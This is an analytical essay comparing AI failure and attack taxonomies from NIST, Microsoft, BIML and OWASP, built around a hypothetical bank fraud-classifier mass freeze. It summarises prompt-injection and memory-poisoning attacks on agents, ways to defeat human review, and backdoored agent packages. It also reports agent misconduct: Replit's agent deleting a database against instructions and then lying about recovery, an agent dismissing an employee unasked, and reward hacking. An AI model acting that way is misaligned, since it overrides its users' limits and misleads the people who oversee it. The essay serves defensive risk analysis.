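The first version of the index needs some corrections. It omits two numbers that appear in the text, .016 and .017. Attribute inference, working out a sensitive detail about someone in the training data from other known details, is defined but has no number, so a contract can't cite it by number. Clean-label poisoning has the same number under two goals, while model poisoning has a different number under each. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on the page where the index by Vassilev and colleagues begins. The numbers don't include the edition, so a contract that cites one should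 name the edition too.

### NIST's work on agents in 2026

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of the taxonomy's next edition. Its only listed author is Maia Hamin, who co-authored the 2025 edition. The abstract gives the same dividing principles, but the document is in a new series, and its number changes from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. The draft also uses "SI" in place of "AI". According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

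Other NIST projects address agents through security controls. NIST (2026) lists separate control overlays (sets of security controls adapted to a particular kind of system) for agents, language models, prediction and classification. In October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own traceable identity and minimal, temporary access, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The prediction and classification overlays are more relevant to a bank with a fraud detector.

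NIST has also begun to define failures that no attacker causes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the measures that ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. Prompt injection therefore remains in the attack taxonomy, and the new term covers agents that exceed their limits on their own.

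Neither document covers the bank's mass freeze. No one attacked the classifier, and it didn't exceed its instructions, because the bank had approved the automatic freezes. The new definition also concerns agents that typically contain a generative model.

### What the attacker-based principles exclude

Vassilev divides AI risk into adversarial risk, which comes from deliberate actions, and inherent risk, which includes errors and flaws in implementation. He leaves inherent risk to other standards but names only one in that passage. Judging by its title, that standard covers generative AI and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), so it is little help to a bank whose fraud classifier has become inaccurate.

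One common cause of such inaccuracy is drift, a gradual change in the data that a model receives. If customers slowly adopt a new way of paying rent, the classifier may raise more false alarms each month. The taxonomy includes drift in the example of the industrial plant, where engineers retrain the detector to keep up with changes in normal operation, but only because an attacker can exploit the retraining. It has no category for a detector that goes out of date and misses a fault.

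Untested conditions are a similar case. The landlord's change of bank produced payments unlike those in the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues call detecting such unfamiliar inputs an important challenge. A detector might have helped the bank whether the payments came from tenants or from an extortionist, but the taxonomy would classify only the extortionist's payments.

The scheme doesn't cover operators who stop paying attention, even when an attacker is involved. Vassilev and colleagues mention research suggesting that engineers who rely too much on AI coding assistants may write less secure code, and they worry that an attacker could exploit this trust. None of the six attacker capabilities includes influence over the people who supervise a model. For example, an attacker could exploit the limited time of the bank's reviewer by causing so many false alarms that she approved everything.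 The index could record the misleading payments, but not the failed review.

The principles could also cover failures that involve no attacker. The questions about the type of system and the stage already apply to such failures, and the question about goals would too if it were reworded as "Which property did the system lose?" The mass freeze would then count as a loss of availability in a deployed predictive system. Only the questions about the attacker's capabilities and knowledge would need replacing, perhaps with questions about what changed and which control failed.

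## Microsoft and Berryville lists that include failures without an attacker

NIST's questions about the attacker leave out accidents, but two older lists for machine learning include both attacks and accidents. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard published one in November 2019, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a US research group, published the other in January 2020. In 2025, Microsoft's AI red team produced a similar list for agents. The compilers mostly studied systems and asked how they could go wrong, rather than counting incidents.

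Lists that combine attacks with accidental failures predate the Microsoft and Berryville lists. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) describes a 1994 classification by Peter Neumann that included both inadvertent mistakes in operation and wilful misuse. The paper also argues against using "misuse" as a general heading, because the word implies intent and leaves out failures that begin with an oversight.

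### Why Microsoft wanted one vocabulary

Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks in two years, too many for engineers, lawyers and policymakers to follow (*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, 2019). Attacks and accidents already had separate taxonomies. Kumar and colleagues combined the two because people who depend on machine learning systems need to understand how they fail, whether the cause is an adversary or the system's design.

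They also wanted different professions to use the same terms for machine learning failures. They discussed an early version of the list with Microsoft's own teams and 23 outside partners, and found that developers and lawyers often mistook these failures for familiar software attacks such as data theft. That mistake could mislead an investigation. For example, someone can recover training records by querying a model without copying any file, so an investigator who searches the logs for a stolen file will find nothing.

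Microsoft then changed its software development process so that engineers check machine learning systems against a threat model before release. Its incident responders now have a standard way to classify the vulnerabilities they find.

The list contains 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system. Seven of them break no technical access rule:

- altering an input;
- poisoning the training data;
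- model inversion;
- membership inference;
- model stealing;
- reprogramming a model to do a different task;
- making physical objects that fool a model, such as special eyewear.

In one example of model stealing, researchers copied a credit-risk model in ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries the same way a customer would. The remaining four attacks do abuse access or trust. A dishonest provider can recover a customer's training data or plant a backdoor. An attacker can tamper with a model that others download or exploit an ordinary flaw in the supporting software.

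The seven attacks that break no access rule are a good reason to keep attacks and accidents in one list. When an attacker behaves like any other user, the defender often can't tell from the system's records whether anybody meant harm. A burst of unfamiliar payments from an extortionist would look much the same to the bank as the burst from the landlord's tenants.

### Reward hacking, side effects and other accidents

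Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This definition fits the bank's mass freeze, because the software did exactly what the bank had approved.

The list has six unintentional failures. Two of them, reward hacking and side effects, concern reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by reward. In reward hacking, the system earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, if engineers reward a building's heating controller for keeping the thermostat at 20 degrees with as little energy as possible, the controller could learn to heat only the room that contains the thermostat.

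A side effect is damage that a system does while achieving its goal. Kumar and colleagues borrow the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they are unlikely to think of everything else in the room.

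Distributional shift means that conditions after training differ from those the system learned in. In one experiment, researchers trained two agents to reach a goal in a simulated world without touching lava. When the researchers then moved the lava slightly, the agents failed to avoid it. The goal had not changed, so a better reward might not have helped.

Incomplete testing happens when engineers fail to test a system in the conditions it will meet. A team might test a car's vision system on stop signs that an attacker has altered but forget that wind can knock a sign down, in which case the ability to recognise altered signs doesn't help.

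The other two entries are natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that a model happens to get wrong, and common corruptions such as fog, noise or a change in brightness. Neither fits the definition of an unintentional failure very well. A model that misreads a foggy photograph has given a wrong answer, so its output isn't "formally correct" in any obvious sense.

Some entries also overlap. The mass freeze was a distributional shift, because the tenants' payments differed from the training data. It was also a case of incomplete testing, because large landlords do change banks and the bank could have simulated this. An analyst could avoid counting the event twice by recording the shift as the failure and the missing test as the weakness that allowed it.

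*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating Microsoft's intentional failures as candidates for CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. Incomplete testing seems a better candidate because it is a mistake a developer can correct. An altered input is an attack, and CWE doesn't list attacks.

Another objection is that incomplete testing has little to do with machine learning in particular. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift and natural adversarial examples as additional failures of machine learning. It groups inadequate testing with coding errors and ambiguous requirements, as faults that any software project can have.

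### How BIML divided a learning system

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divided a diagram of a generic learning system into nine components and asked what could go wrong in each. They expect a risk to the generic system will almost certainly apply to a specific one, so an engineer can start from their list. The table shows each component in the bank's fraud classifier, with one of BIML's risks for it.

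| Component | At the bank | One risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Payments and customers' answers | The data change or stop arriving |
| Dataset assembly | Matching payments with answers | Processing removes the detail that matters |
| Datasets | Training, validation and test sets | The test set is too similar to the training set |
| Learning algorithm | Monthly retraining | Training on a different chip gives a different result |
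| Evaluation | Accuracy check before release | The test data don't resemble real payments |
| Inputs | New payments | The data are too messy to process |
| Model | The trained classifier | Somebody reuses it for an unsuitable purpose |
| Inference algorithm | Software that scores each payment | The bank relies on a model that nobody understands |
| Outputs | Scores sent to the freezing software | An attacker changes a score on the way |

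After examining the components, McGraw and colleagues looked for risks that emerge only in the system as a whole. Two of these concern human oversight. In "overconfidence", people treat a model's output as reliable and stop examining it, which also makes an attack harder to notice. In "cry wolf", a model raises so many alarms that people ignore them. Neither entry quite describes the mistake of the bank's reviewer, because she approved the alarms instead of ignoring them and may have had doubts but no time to act on them.

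McGraw and colleagues count 78 risks in all. Two entries under the inference algorithm share the number 3, however, so the document contains 79.

The Berryville analysis separates risks from attacks, which it defines as coordinated exploits of a set of risks. It can therefore include a risk even if no known attack uses it. It sorts attacks into six categories, according to whether the attacker manipulates or extracts the data, the inputs or the model.

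### The ten risks BIML put first

McGraw and colleagues selected the ten risks on the long list that they believed were most important. They divide these into deliberate actions by an attacker and "intrinsic design flaws", which arise when well-meaning engineers make mistakes. They don't label each entry, so the last column below is based on their descriptions.

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong | Needs an attacker? |
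|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial examples | Small malicious changes to an input cause a wrong answer | Yes |
| 2 | Data poisoning | Somebody manipulates the training data | Yes |
| 3 | Online system manipulation | Somebody steers a model that keeps learning while in use | Yes |
| 4 | Transfer learning attack | A model inherits an attacker's hidden behaviour from the model it builds on | Yes |
| 5 | Data confidentiality | Somebody extracts sensitive training data from the model | Yes |
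| 6 | Data trustworthiness | The data are unsuitable or come from unreliable sources | No |
| 7 | Reproducibility | Nobody can reproduce the system, and nobody notices | No |
| 8 | Overfitting | The model memorises its training data and does badly on new data | No |
| 9 | Encoding integrity | The way engineers represent the data biases the model | No |
| 10 | Output integrity | Somebody alters the model's output before it reaches its destination | Yes |

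Encoding integrity is the least familiar of these. Suppose a team trains a classifier on photographs and information about the camera. If the dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photographs and the cat pictures mostly come from Facebook, the model may learn to distinguish the two kinds of file without learning what a cat looks like.

Some of the attacks in the table also have accidental versions. A model that keeps learning can drift away from its purpose without an attacker, and a base model can be unsuitable for the new task. OWASP's later machine learning list has close counterparts to all six attacks but no entry for any of the four design flaws.

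BIML ranks its risks by judgement. McGraw and colleagues publish no vote, score or incident count, and they say they did the work mostly to organise their own thinking. They rank adversarial examples first, even though they warn that this risk gets so much attention that it may drown out others.

In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw estimates that the datasets behind a system account for at least 60% of its security risk. Only 28 of the 78 risks (about 36%) belong to the three data components. Both figures could be right, since a few data risks could be far more serious than the rest, but the analysis has no measure of seriousness that could confirm his estimate.

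BIML has since applied its method to language models. According to BIML's *Results* page, that analysis covers 81 risks and includes its own top ten.

### Microsoft's taxonomy for agents

Microsoft's red team returned to the subject in April 2025 with a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail and the consequences of each. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team built the list by cataloguing failures from its tests of Microsoft's own agents, asking groups across the company to refine it, and interviewing outside practitioners who build agents.

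Bryan, Severi and colleagues add in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* that the team reviewed code and threat models and considered agents that nobody had yet built. They looked for failures in five abilities: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents. Their general definition of an agent would cover a machine-learned heating controller, but the analysis concerns agents built on generative models.

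Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures separates security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, which occur in other AI systems too but are more likely or more harmful in agents.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 entries, such as a malicious agent that impersonates a trusted one | 4 entries, such as an agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety |
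| Existing | 10 entries, such as excessive agency | 7 entries, such as misinterpretation of instructions |

Each of the 27 entries has at least one sample scenario. The scenarios involve no attacker in 13 entries, including all 11 safety entries. The other two are security entries, excessive agency and loss of data provenance (losing track of where information came from and who may see it).

Excessive agency occurs when an agent has too little direction and takes actions beyond what people expect of it. In the sample scenario, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and fires the employee without asking the manager.

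This is hard to reconcile with a scenario that Bryan and colleagues classify under safety. An agent told to add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the existing entries to make room. This is a side effect as the 2019 list defines it, although the agent need not have been trained by reinforcement learning. It is also a clear loss of integrity and availability, which should make it a security failure.

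The dismissal harms a person, which sounds more like a safety failure. It could count as a loss of integrity because the agent changed a personnel record without approval, but then the deleted database should count too. The division between security and safety is therefore not a reliable way to assign work. If a company gave its security team only the security entries, that team might never consider an agent that wipes a database by mistake.

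Human review also appears in both the security and safety entries. In the security entry "Human-in-the-loop bypass," an attacker gets around an approval step or persuades somebody to approve a malicious action. In the safety entry "Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent," the agent asks for approval but gives the person too little information to judge. In the sample scenario, a user agrees to let the agent send an email without seeing the recipients or contents, and a sensitive document goes to the wrong people.

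Two more safety entries concern people's ability to supervise an agent over time. One is a lack of records, which leaves an organisation unable to explain a decision. The other is that staff hand over a task so completely that they lose the knowledge to do it themselves. These entries cover more oversight failures than OWASP's machine learning list or ATLAS does.

These lists still don't cover the bank's reviewer, who had 4,000 cases to judge. Nobody deceived her, and she may have had all the information she needed. Bryan and colleagues discuss an overloaded reviewer only in a scenario where an attacker exploits the overload. An entry for review that fails under an ordinary workload would fill the gap.

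### What the 2026 revision added

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) announced a second version of the taxonomy. It describes the first version as "largely forward-looking" and bases the revision on 12 months of red-team tests against deployed agents. The tests confirmed some of the original predictions, contradicted others and exposed failures the team had not anticipated. The announcement doesn't list the predictions that failed, so readers can't tell how accurate the first version was.

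The revision adds seven failures:

- compromise of the tools, templates and other components that an agent takes from outside suppliers;
- redirection of an agent's goal;
- false claims of identity or permission between agents;
- deceptive visual content aimed at agents that operate a screen;
- contamination of the information an agent gathers during a session;
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools;
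- disclosure of how an agent works.

The first six describe an adversary's actions, and disclosure matters mainly because it helps an adversary plan the next step. No accidents were added to the list, probably because red-team members play attackers. They find attacks and have little reason to watch an agent do routine work for months until it deletes something by mistake. Trials in ordinary use and internal incident reviews would be better ways to find accidents.

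Microsoft's testers defeated human review "at very high frequency", more consistently than they exploited any other failure. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are harmful or hard to reverse, descriptions that come from the action itself instead of the agent's account of it, and monitoring of how many approvals an agent requests. Monitoring would also help when there is no attacker. The bank would have seen a sudden rise to 4,000 freezes and known that something was wrong before the reviewer confirmed the first one.

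The phrase "very high frequency" gives no figure, and even a percentage would not have told readers how common the problem is outside tests. Bryan and colleagues do give percentages for an experiment in which they used a single email to plant a malicious instruction in an email assistant's memory. The assistant then forwarded confidential correspondence in 40% of the relevant cases, and in more than 80% when they told it to consult its memory before every reply. These results show how well the attack works on one test system, not how common it is.

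### Finding risks before there are incidents

The main advantage of these methods is that people can use them before a failure occurs. This is useful for predictive models, whose failures seldom reach a public database. The bank could have gone through BIML's nine components before its classifier scored any payments. Asking what happens when the data change could have led somebody to think of a landlord moving its rent account. In *Threat Model Thursday*, a review of published threat models, Shostack (2020) called BIML's work an important step towards systematic and comprehensive analysis.

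Without data on how often each failure occurs, a team with time to address only three risks has to rely on the compilers' judgement or its own. Microsoft presents its agent taxonomy as a tool for threat modelling, not a compliance checklist. Readers should ask whether each entry could occur in their system and whether they would detect it. Kumar and colleagues call their list a living document and prescribe no defences, because the right defence depends on the scenario.

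Those are fair answers for lists without a ranking, but BIML has more to explain because it ranks its ten risks. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to start from the list, analyse their own system and then deal with the most serious problems first. Engineers who follow that advice will replace BIML's order with their own, so the published ranking matters most to readers who never do the analysis.

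Incident records could eventually supply some of the missing numbers. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) presents a way to label incidents with the technology involved and the technical cause of the failure. If analysts labelled enough incidents, they could see, for example, whether distributional shift occurs more often than overfitting. But public reports of events like the mass freeze often lack the technical detail.

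### Whether quality defects belong in a security list

A list that covers failures without an attacker can easily grow to cover every kind of poor engineering. BIML's system-wide risks include "loss of confidence", in which people abandon a useful model after seeing it make a few mistakes. That could cost the bank money, but it is hard to see why a security team should be responsible for it.

McGraw and colleagues defend their broad scope by arguing that an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure. In slides for a later talk, McGraw adds that insecure systems invite attacks and that some security risks don't require an attacker. For that reason, he prefers the term "machine learning security" to "adversarial machine learning".

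The defence is convincing for overfitting. An attacker needs to change an input only slightly to fool an overfit model, and a model that has memorised its training records is also more likely to reveal them. The defence is less convincing for reproducibility, which affects security more indirectly. Poor reporting makes people overconfident in a system, and they may then overlook a weakness. Reliability may well be necessary for security, but if that were enough reason to list a risk, any defect that made a system less reliable would qualify.

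This defence also does little to justify listing the mass freeze, because it depends on how a defect might help a future attacker. Kumar and colleagues have a more direct reason to include such a case, since they think people need to understand unsafe outcomes whatever the cause. By their reasoning, the freeze would belong in the list even if no attacker could profit from it.

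## How the OWASP list for AI agents treats autonomy

Microsoft's red team divides agents' failures into security and safety failures, but OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) does not. Some of its ten entries cover harm that nobody intended. Whether an entry requires an attacker often depends on a few words in its definition, and OWASP's examples don't always match that definition.

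### How OWASP made the list

The list grew out of a longer taxonomy, which HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) describes as an intentionally broad set of threats numbered T01 to T17. The compilers drew a diagram of a typical agent, with its model, memory and tools, and looked for threats to each part, much as BIML did for learning systems. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the current version of the taxonomy, leaves out general threats that other OWASP guides already cover, so it has no separate supply chain threat. The top ten has one in fourth place, so the compilers evidently didn't apply the same rule to both, even though OWASP updated the taxonomy in the same month to match the list.

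The top ten received far more review than OWASP's machine learning list. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with input. The expert review board included Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Peter Bryan of Microsoft, who each co-wrote their organisation's taxonomy. In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, also describes a public consultation that involved JPMorgan, Airbus and Britain's financial regulator.

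Neither the slides nor OWASP's announcements mention a vote, an incident count or a threshold for including a risk. The slides promise an "evidence-driven refresh" that combines real incidents with expert views, but don't explain how the compilers weighed the two.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario insist in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that the risks "are not theoretical", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. They also don't separate crimes from researchers' demonstrations, as ATLAS's maturity levels would. For example, according to the slides, Positive Security carried out the attack on AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, so it shows that the attack is possible but not that criminals use it.

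The table's last column is based on OWASP's definitions as they appear in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a Resilient Cyber blog post by Chris Hughes, another member of the review board.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident in the launch post | Attacker required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers change what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data | Yes |
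| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe or unintended way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | No |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Somebody exploits the authority that an agent inherits or passes on | None | Yes |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other component is malicious or altered | An exploit of GitHub's connector for agents | Yes |
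| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Attackers get the agent to write or run harmful code | AutoGPT | Yes |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Adversaries plant false information that the agent later relies on | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini | Yes |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents don't check each other's messages properly, so outsiders can fake them | None | No, the weakness is enough |
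| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent | None | No |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An adversary or a bad design exploits people's trust in an agent | None | No |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A malicious or compromised agent departs from its function or scope | Replit, a coding agent that deleted a database | Unclear |

A "yes" in the table can have exceptions. OWASP's examples for ASI05 include harmful code that a model makes up without prompting from an attacker.

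### The model as component and as actor

OWASP has separate lists for language-model applications and agents because it treats the model differently in each. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, explains that the language-model list covers a model that receives input and produces output, while the agent list covers a model that acts, using tools, memory and authority that people have delegated to it. A language-model application typically fails by producing a bad output that a person or another program then uses. An agent can do damage through a sequence of actions even when every output looks sensible. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* warns that such a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would probably not approve.

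The bank's fraud classifier meets only part of OWASP's description of an actor, which combines authority with choice. It has authority to freeze accounts, but it doesn't plan a series of steps or choose between tools. The mass freeze required only authority, which suggests that authority matters more than planning for some of the worst accidents.

OWASP's list for language models includes Excessive Agency, which covers surplus functions, permissions and autonomy and ranks third in the 2026 edition. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP had already discussed excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper for agents. The agent list has no entry called Excessive Agency and now covers these problems under several other entries. Surplus functions fit best under Tool Misuse, and surplus permissions under Identity and Privilege Abuse.

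No entry in OWASP's list for AI agents clearly replaces the language-model list's coverage of excessive autonomy. The agent list addresses it mainly through "least agency", a control that OWASP recommends against tool misuse. Least agency limits an agent's freedom to act, much as least privilege limits its access. Builders who move from the language-model list to the agent list, as OWASP recommends, therefore lose a useful entry. Excessive Agency, in the language-model list, is a weakness they can look for before anything goes wrong, for example by listing every action that an agent may take without approval. Tool Misuse and Rogue Agents, in the agent list, describe what an agent does once something has gone wrong.

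### Cascading failures

OWASP defines a cascading failure as a single fault that spreads across autonomous agents and compounds into harm to the whole system. The fault may be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. The definition therefore requires harm that arises through this spread, but it doesn't require an attacker or a specific weakness. Snyk's training course *Cascading Failures* also distinguishes the entry by how a fault spreads rather than where it started.

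The example in Sotiropoulos's slides closely resembles the mass freeze. An agent that monitors a company's network mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents treat its alert as authoritative and start shutting down systems and cutting off parts of the network, so the company causes its own outage. The damage is the same whether the first agent hallucinated the attack or an attacker injected the alert.

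At the bank, the classifier also labelled something harmless as an attack, and the software acted on that label. But the bank has one model, a fixed rule and a human reviewer, not several autonomous agents. The same error occurred 4,000 times in parallel instead of passing from one agent to the next.

It could still become a cascade at the end of the month, when the bank retrains the classifier on the reviewer's decisions. She confirmed the freezes in bulk, so the training data would include thousands of rent payments labeled as scams, and the retrained model might freeze even more accounts on the next rent day. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists a similar pattern among agents that rely on each other's outputs and calls it "feedback-loop amplification".

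Three of the four faults in OWASP's definition already have their own entries, so this category overlaps with them. It is still worth having because it calls for different controls. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and separation between agents, which contain the damage whatever the original fault was. A limit on automatic freezes would also have contained the damage at the bank.

### Human-agent trust exploitation

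In this entry, a person takes the harmful action because an agent has influenced them. OWASP's definition covers "adversaries or misaligned designs" that exploit people's trust to influence decisions, extract sensitive information or steer outcomes for malicious purposes. The risk can therefore come from a weakness in the design, without an attacker, although the phrase "for malicious purposes" makes it less clear how far OWASP meant to include honest mistakes. The shorter wording in Sotiropoulos's slides, marked as a release candidate, mentions only attackers.

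In one example from the slides, an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, which influences the assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment is safe because it has verified the company's policy requirements, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. Resilient Cyber reports other examples that can occur without an attacker, such as an agent whose reasoning is so opaque that users have to take its output on trust, or a process with no final check before the software carries out what the user accepted.

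ASI09 is therefore the entry closest to an oversight failure, but it covers only people whom an agent has misled. Sotiropoulos includes "Scaling Human Oversight" among four new kinds of risk that agents bring, yet none of the ten definitions covers a reviewer who, like the bank's reviewer, has too many cases.

The lack of an entry on overload matters because the remedies for overload and misplaced trust can conflict. Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP recommends explicit confirmations to counter misplaced trust. Another confirmation might well prompt an employee who approves three payments a day to look more closely, but a reviewer with 4,000 cases would have to make 4,000 more clicks and would probably read each case less carefully. An entry on overload would direct builders towards fewer and better-chosen approvals.

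### Rogue agents

OWASP defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope". Such agents act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically among other agents or people. On its face, the definition requires an attacker, because somebody has to compromise an agent or build a malicious one.

The incident OWASP chose involved Replit's coding agent, which invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a live database. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, users had explicitly instructed it to change nothing. The agent then fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker was involved and the agent was not compromised, so the incident doesn't fit a category for malicious or compromised agents unless "malicious"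 describes behaviour rather than anyone's intention.

Vendors have resolved the contradiction in different ways. Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* limits the entry to misalignment that develops without an attacker, which is nearly the opposite of the definition's wording. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* allows any cause, including prompt injection, and focuses on how the agent behaves once it starts to deviate. One of its examples is reward hacking, in which an agent told to cut costs deletes a company's backups because that saves the most money.

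PointGuard's reading is the most workable, since an analyst can often see what an agent did long before anyone knows why. But it makes the entry an outcome category, so applying it depends on what counts as a deviation. "Intended function" and "authorized scope" are different tests, and the mass freeze deviates only from the first, because the bank had authorised it but never intended it. Without the words "malicious or compromised", the definition could cover the bank's classifier, which few people would call rogue.

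That wording is also hard to apply to an agent built as a weapon. Help Net Security describes hackerbot-claw, an attack bot that broke into open-source projects in early 2026 and needed no human direction after its launch. The bot was malicious, but it did what its makers intended. Its behavior counts as a deviation only if "authorized scope" means what the victims would have allowed.

### The evidence that arrived in 2026

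OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a 2026 survey, provides much of the evidence that the launch post lacked. Help Net Security reports that the previous edition catalogued plausible threats, while this one has CVE identifiers, vendor advisories or breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk. The article doesn't name the exceptions or sort the cases by entry, but OWASP's definitions are enough to match most cases to an entry.

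The supply chain entry has the clearest support:

- Someone published 15 clean versions of postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to outside tools, then added one line of code that stole data.
- In March 2026, hackerbot-claw put two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, on the main public repository for Python packages. They stayed there for about three hours, and people downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times.

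Several product flaws fit the OWASP category Unexpected Code Execution. One in Cursor, a coding tool, let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that pre-approved commands ran harmful code. Cursor approved these commands automatically, which made the attack easier. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's output could change the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain the agent. Another flaw, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, allowed remote code execution through widely used software for connecting agents to tools.

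This evidence comes mainly from coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories (57), followed by Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). A high count may mean that a product has many flaws, or that many people examine it and its developers publish the findings. The counts are weak evidence about agents that manage a company's purchasing or schedule its deliveries.

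Advisories also tend to omit accidents, which may not involve a flaw that anyone would report. The survey's example of a failure without an attacker is Replit, where an agent deleted a database. OWASP uses this case to argue that the same teams should handle safety and security when agents act on live data, because an attacker would use prompt injection to exploit the same permissions that allowed the deletion.

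That is a better argument for listing accidents than the claim that unreliable systems are insecure, but it justifies including an accident only if the control that prevents it would also stop an attack. The mass freeze qualifies because a limit on freezes would also hinder an extortionist. The argument doesn't cover controls that work only against attacks. For example, a filter for hidden instructions would not have helped Replit's users, because the agent invented the task itself.

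### One technique in six categories

OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories, so the categories can't be mutually exclusive if analysts sort incidents by technique. A single attack can also fall under several categories. In EchoLeak, a hidden instruction redirected the agent (ASI01), which used its legitimate access to email (ASI02) and leaked data with the victim's permissions (arguably ASI03). Lakera, a security company, presents the categories as phases of a breach, in which a compromise of one agent spreads through messages and shared components. On that reading, an incident would normally belong to several categories, much as an incident in Howard and Longstaff's taxonomy spans several columns.

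Dividing prompt injection among six entries makes sense because a single entry would hide the different controls it requires. Help Net Security explains that language models process instructions and retrieved text as a single stream, with no reliable way to mark which parts are commands. If builders can't remove this cause, they need controls at each point where it does damage, such as limits on tools, separate credentials and checks on what enters memory. The overlap between entries is mostly harmless for readers who want to know what to protect.

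Ambiguity about where to file an incident does more harm to a ranking that relies on counts, because the filing rule can determine which entry comes first. Suppose OWASP collected 100 incidents, of which 60 began with prompt injection and the other 40 were spread evenly over the ten entries. If analysts filed each incident by its first step, Agent Goal Hijack would have 64 incidents and every other entry would have 4. If they filed by the final damage, and the 60 were spread evenly over six entries including Agent Goal Hijack, it would have only 14, level with the other five.

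The Replit incident shows that the problem isn't limited to prompt injection. OWASP's definition of Tool Misuse covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool in an unintended way while staying within its authorised privileges, and gives deleting valuable data as an example. If "privileges" means technical permissions, this describes the Replit incident very well. The same event could therefore count under either the second entry or the tenth.

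This has not distorted the order so far, because OWASP hasn't claimed to derive it from counts. It would matter if the next edition used incident data, as the 2026 language-model list did. OWASP is still collecting cases, including a roundup of six exploits from the second quarter of 2026, but selected examples can't show which risks are most frequent. To count incidents, OWASP would also need a tie-breaking rule like Howard and Longstaff's. It could, for example, file each incident by the earliest point at which the builder could have stopped the harm.

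### Agents without a language model

OWASP's taxonomy covers only agents based on large language models, on the grounds that they are more capable and more widely used than earlier kinds, though it acknowledges that reinforcement learning helped drive the first wave of agents. Many systems that act on their own still contain no language model. The table shows whether each of the ten entries applies to three of them: a trading program, a warehouse robot and a controller that has learned to run part of an electricity grid.

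| Entry | Does it carry over? | Example or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hardly | False prices can mislead the trading program, but its goal is fixed in its code |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Yes | The robot uses its lift as permitted and stacks pallets across a fire exit |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Yes | A thief exploits a trading program whose account can also move clients' money |
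| ASI04 Supply Chain | Yes | The robot arrives with a vision model that somebody has tampered with |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | No | The grid controller only chooses switch settings and can't write or run code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Partly | A controller that keeps learning can absorb false readings, which is ordinary data poisoning |
| ASI07 Inter-Agent Communication | Yes | Robots accept false positions from an impostor and collide |
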